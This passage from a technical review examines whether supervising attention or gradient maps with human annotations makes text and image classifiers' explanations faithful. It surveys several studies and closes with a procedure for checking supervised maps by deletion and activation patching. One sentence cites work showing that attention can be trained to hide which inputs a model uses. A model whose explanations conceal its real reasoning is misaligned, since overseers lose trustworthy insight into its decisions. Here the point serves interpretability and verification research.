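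This is good evidence that supervision makes highlights more convincing. But the workers did almost the same task as the annotators, who had marked passages that supported a label. A model trained to reproduce those marks should do well on the workers' task, whether or not its decision depends on the highlighted sentences.

Convincing highlights can also hide mistakes. When both models misclassified a review, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues say the sample is too small to draw conclusions from, and going by their accuracy figures, it included only about nine reviews. If the pattern holds, supervised highlights would make it harder for a moderator checking flagged posts to spot false positives.

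In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will fail. They randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool to nine groups. Everyone first looked at bird photographs and a network's guesses at the species. One group saw no explanations, and five each saw heat maps from a different attribution method. The other three saw different kinds of explanations, such as how a picture would have to change for the network to name a different bird.

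Participants then predicted whether the network would classify each image correctly. Akula and Zhu measured the percentage of the network's correct answers that participants expected to be correct, and the percentage of its errors that they expected to be errors. The heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanations. Two of the other groups did significantly better than the heat-map groups. Participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

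Despite the title, none of these heat maps showed attention weights or was trained to match human marks, so the study is only indirect evidence about supervised maps. With about 20 people per group, it could also have missed a modest benefit. A heat map on the bird shows where the evidence is, but not why the network chose one species over another, and a supervised map that matched the bird's outline more closely wouldn't explain that choice either. Neither study tested whether supervised attention helps people catch a model's errors.

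### One supervised layer and the layers below it

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* has the most direct evidence on whether supervision changes what a text classifier uses. The researchers trained BigBird on short film-review excerpts (SST) with 15 random seeds per setting. They supervised the top layer's [CLS] attention, averaged over the heads, then compared the human annotations with several maps from the same model.

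They scored each map by AUC, the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. Supervision raised the AUC of top-layer attention from 35.6% to 78.6%. Two of the other methods, DecompX and ALTI, trace each word's contribution through the whole model. DecompX, in a version that includes the final classifier, went from 58.5% to 58.4%. ALTI rose from 59.0% to 64.5%, but its scores depend partly on the attention weights of every layer, including the top one, so they should rise a little even if nothing else has changed.

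One layer can satisfy the alignment loss because much of the decision may already be in the [CLS] vector when it reaches that layer. The residual connection carries this vector past the attention step. Leaving out the processing that follows, the evidence for a positive label is roughly

$$s = c + \sum_i a_i v_i ,$$

where $c$ is the evidence that [CLS] brings from below, $a_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$, and $v_i$ is the evidence that the word's vector adds. Suppose $c$ is 3 and three words have values of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, $s$ is 2.95 and the probability of a positive label is 0.950. If training moves the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, $s$ is 3.16 and the probability is 0.959. The map has turned around, but the prediction still rests on $c$, which the lower layers may have computed from unmarked words.

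The researchers' layer-by-layer scores fit this account. Supervision improved the match with human marks only in the top layer. Under methods that the training had not targeted, supervised and unsupervised models ranked words about as similarly as two unsupervised models with different seeds did. When the researchers trained a model on the alignment loss alone, with no sentiment labels, its attention reached an AUC of 89.0%. A model can therefore learn to highlight the right words without learning to classify sentiment.

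Supervised attention also raised the average macro F1 on full-length film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. The researchers point out that a few unsupervised runs did badly on new kinds of review, which lowered the unsupervised average, and that supervision made such runs less common. The other attribution methods show little sign that supervision made the model rely more on marked words. SHAP values likewise barely followed the supervised attention in the random-word experiments.

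### Making the whole model agree

A loss on a whole-model map is harder to satisfy in one layer. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers together. If $R_l$ is the rollout up to layer $l$, $\hat A^{(l)}$ is that layer's matrix with the residual connection added, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, then

$$R_l=\hat A^{(l)}R_{l-1},\qquad \frac{\partial R_l}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \hat A^{(l)}}{\partial\theta}\,R_{l-1}+\hat A^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial R_{l-1}}{\partial\theta}.$$

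The last term passes the training signal to the attention weights of the layer below, and this step repeats down to the first layer. A loss on top-layer attention lacks this term, so it affects lower layers only through the vectors they pass up.

At ordinary supervision weights, training on rollout achieved almost nothing. Its AUC went from 27.9% to 28.7%, because the researchers had chosen their settings for good classification, and such settings left the alignment loss high. They then treated the alignment loss as a strict limit:

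$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\le b ,$$

with $b$ close to the lowest value that a model reaches when it trains on the alignment loss alone. The table gives the AUC of each map on SST, in per cent. "Input × gradient" multiplies each word's input vector by the gradient of the output.

| What the training targeted | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
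|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention, ordinary λ | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient, strict limit | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

With a strict limit on rollout, every other map also moved towards the human marks, as would be expected if the model had really come to depend more on the marked words. With a strict limit on attention, the other maps except ALTI still hardly moved.

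The next table shows what this did to classification, as macro F1.

| Test reviews | Labels only | Attention, ordinary λ | Attention, strict limit | Rollout, strict limit | Input × gradient, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Full-length film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 75.8 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
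| Amazon film and TV | 83.9 | 84.1 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

On full-length film reviews, F1 fell from 91.0 to 89.6 with rollout and to 75.8 with gradients. The fall with rollout is about the size of its standard error, so it could be chance. The losses on SST, Yelp and IMDb are much clearer. The 75.8 is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, so some of those models must have failed badly.

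The drop in performance is most likely because the marks leave out evidence the model needs. In "the plot is thin, but I laughed throughout", an annotator might mark only "laughed", although "but" shows which half of the sentence counts. A model that must rely almost entirely on "laughed" can make less use of "but". The strict limit also makes training harder, which alone might explain part of the drop.

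The researchers tested one pretrained model on one task. They used deletion only to check the attribution methods on the unsupervised model, so the evidence that rollout supervision changed what the model used comes from agreement between maps. Even the trained map may not match the human annotations on new kinds of text. On full-length film reviews, ordinary attention supervision raised the AUC of top-layer attention only from 70.0% to 74.6%.

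### Image models trained with outlines

Results from image models are more favourable. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers with segmentation masks, which outline the object in each picture. They call the maps attention, but they supervised Grad-CAM, the gradient-based map used in the embolism and jaw studies. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda(\beta-\alpha),$$

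where $\alpha$ is the map's average value inside the outline and $\beta$ its average outside, and λ is 1.

They trained six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flower. They ran each of the 18 combinations of network and dataset on ten splits of the data. To measure alignment, they divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area the two cover. This overlap was 34% to 81% with supervision and 2% to 14% without it.

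*CAMAL* tested faithfulness by blacking out pixels, from the highest to the lowest value on the map, and recording how fast the network's confidence fell. It also started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the removal test and recover quickly in the insertion test. The paper's main claim, an improvement of more than 35%, comes from a comparison with networks trained to attend to regions chosen by CLIP, a general image-and-text model. Those regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place. Compared with networks that had no attention supervision, the area under the removal curve was 13.6% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher.

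Both tests still show an improvement, and a network that had only become more fragile would not have regained confidence faster. But each network was tested with its own map, so the curves mix changes in the map with changes in the network. An outline of the whole dog might work just as well on the unsupervised network, because blacking out the dog removes nearly all the evidence for its breed. If so, supervision would have produced a better map without changing what the network uses. Testing each map on both networks would show whether this happened.

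In most combinations, classification was at least as good with supervision as without it. But Hundal and colleagues' method was more accurate than using the CLIP regions in only 9 of 18 comparisons, even though its maps were far better aligned. As with random words in text, much of the gain in accuracy did not require accurate targets.

The difference in targets may explain why supervision did so little harm here, while a strict limit on gradients damaged the text classifier. An outline of a dog contains almost everything needed to name its breed, but marked words often leave out some of what matters in a text.

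Unlike *CAMAL*, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) planted a misleading cue. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a cue that correlated with the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then tested networks on images where the cue was random.

Two of their methods trained a gradient map, either to match the outline of the clothing or to avoid everything outside it. These raised the share of the map inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method used the outlines to add training images with everything but the clothing removed, without supervising any map, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the same test images, so all these gains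 are probably somewhat overstated.

They also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue, which shows directly what a network can use to classify an image. Training on the clothing alone shifted the networks away from the cue most reliably when the cue was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. The shift was weaker with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

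When the square matched the label 95% of the time in these experiments, a map that highlighted the square could correctly describe an unsupervised network, even if it looked wrong to a person. Combining all the training methods improved accuracy, reduced the use of the square and moved the maps onto the clothing, but the maps scored worse in a test that removes parts of the image. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour, so they no longer showed how much the network still depended on the square.

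A brain-scan study shows that an explanation map can fall on the right region more often without a clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps when a scan was flipped or cropped, without using tumour outlines. The share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%, but the faithfulness scores were mixed. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the removal score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 both times. They used a single random seed, so none of these small changes is certain.

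### Deletion scores for supervised hate-speech classifiers

For text, Eilertsen and colleagues list deletion scores for several models on HateXplain. Higher comprehensiveness is better, and so is lower sufficiency.

| Model | Map | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | Attention | 0.424 | 0.160 |
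| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | LIME | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | Attention | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Supervised Rational Attention scored 0.417 on comprehensiveness, slightly worse than plain BERT's 0.447. It scored −0.013 on sufficiency, better than plain BERT's 0.057. The gap in comprehensiveness is about 1.6 times the supervised model's standard deviation across seeds, which is 0.019. As with the bias scores, both comparisons are approximate because the data splits differ, and Eilertsen and colleagues give no deletion scores for their classifier without attention supervision.

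The two BERT models of Mathew and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison. With supervision, attention scored worse on both measures, while LIME, which the training did not target, scored better on both. The supervised model evidently relied heavily on some words, but its attention had become a poorer guide to which ones. The table does not show how much these models' scores vary across seeds, so the smaller differences could be noise.

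On the Portuguese comments, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for supervised attention, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP on an unsupervised version of the same model. Supervised attention may have scored lower partly because fewer words were deleted. Judging by precision and recall, it highlighted roughly a quarter fewer words than the other two, but that difference seems too small to explain a score about half as high.

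The negative sufficiency scores mean that the model was more confident when it was given only the highlighted words. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the post distracts it. This could be a bad sign for false positives, because when a friendly post uses a reclaimed slur, the rest of the post makes it harmless. A model that is most confident when given the slur alone may give that context too little weight.

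In one of their examples, the attention map is plausible but the predicted label is wrong. The post, which annotators labelled hate speech, compares refugees to rabid foxes. Without supervision, the head's attention was scattered over neutral words, and the classifier gave hate speech a probability of 7%. With supervision, attention moved to the words that annotators had marked, and the probability rose to 39%. The classifier still chose "offensive", so a reader would see the annotators' reasons for a label that it did not predict.

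### Checking a supervised map

An attention map that looks right is not enough to show that attention explains a decision, since Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that developers can train attention to hide which inputs a model uses. The following procedure checks a supervised map with a method that the training did not target, and by deleting parts of the input.

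1. Train the model with and without attention supervision, with several seeds for each.
2. Compare the human marks with the supervised map and with an attribution method of a different kind, in both models. For supervised attention, input × gradient is cheap and SHAP is slower. For a supervised gradient map, use a method that hides parts of the input, because Dembinsky and colleagues found that improvements carried over mostly to other gradient maps. If only the supervised map improves, there is no sign that the model's reliance has changed.
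3. Delete the supervised map's top words from the supervised model. Compare the fall in confidence with the effect of deleting the same number of random words, and of the top words chosen by the other method.
4. Delete the same words from the unsupervised model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on harmless posts that the model flags. If they contain a suspected cue, such as a group's name, also delete that cue alone.

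Suppose deleting the words the attention map highlights lowers confidence by 0.40 in the supervised model and by 0.39 in the unsupervised one, while random deletion lowers it by 0.10 in both. The map is a useful guide to important words, but those words mattered about as much without supervision. If the unsupervised model's confidence falls by only 0.20, supervision has probably made the model depend on them more. If deleting the words chosen by the other method lowers the supervised model's confidence by 0.60, its attention map misses important evidence.

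A developer with access to the model's internals can also test whether the supervised head affects the model's decision. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* uses activation patching, which copies values from one run of a model into another. The researchers masked the words that experts had marked as biased, ran the model on the altered sentence, and restored one head's output at a time from the original run. They measured how much each restored head changed the prediction of a simple classifier they had trained on the final [CLS] vector. If restoring the supervised head hardly changes the prediction, the attention map describes a part of the model that contributes little to the decision by itself.
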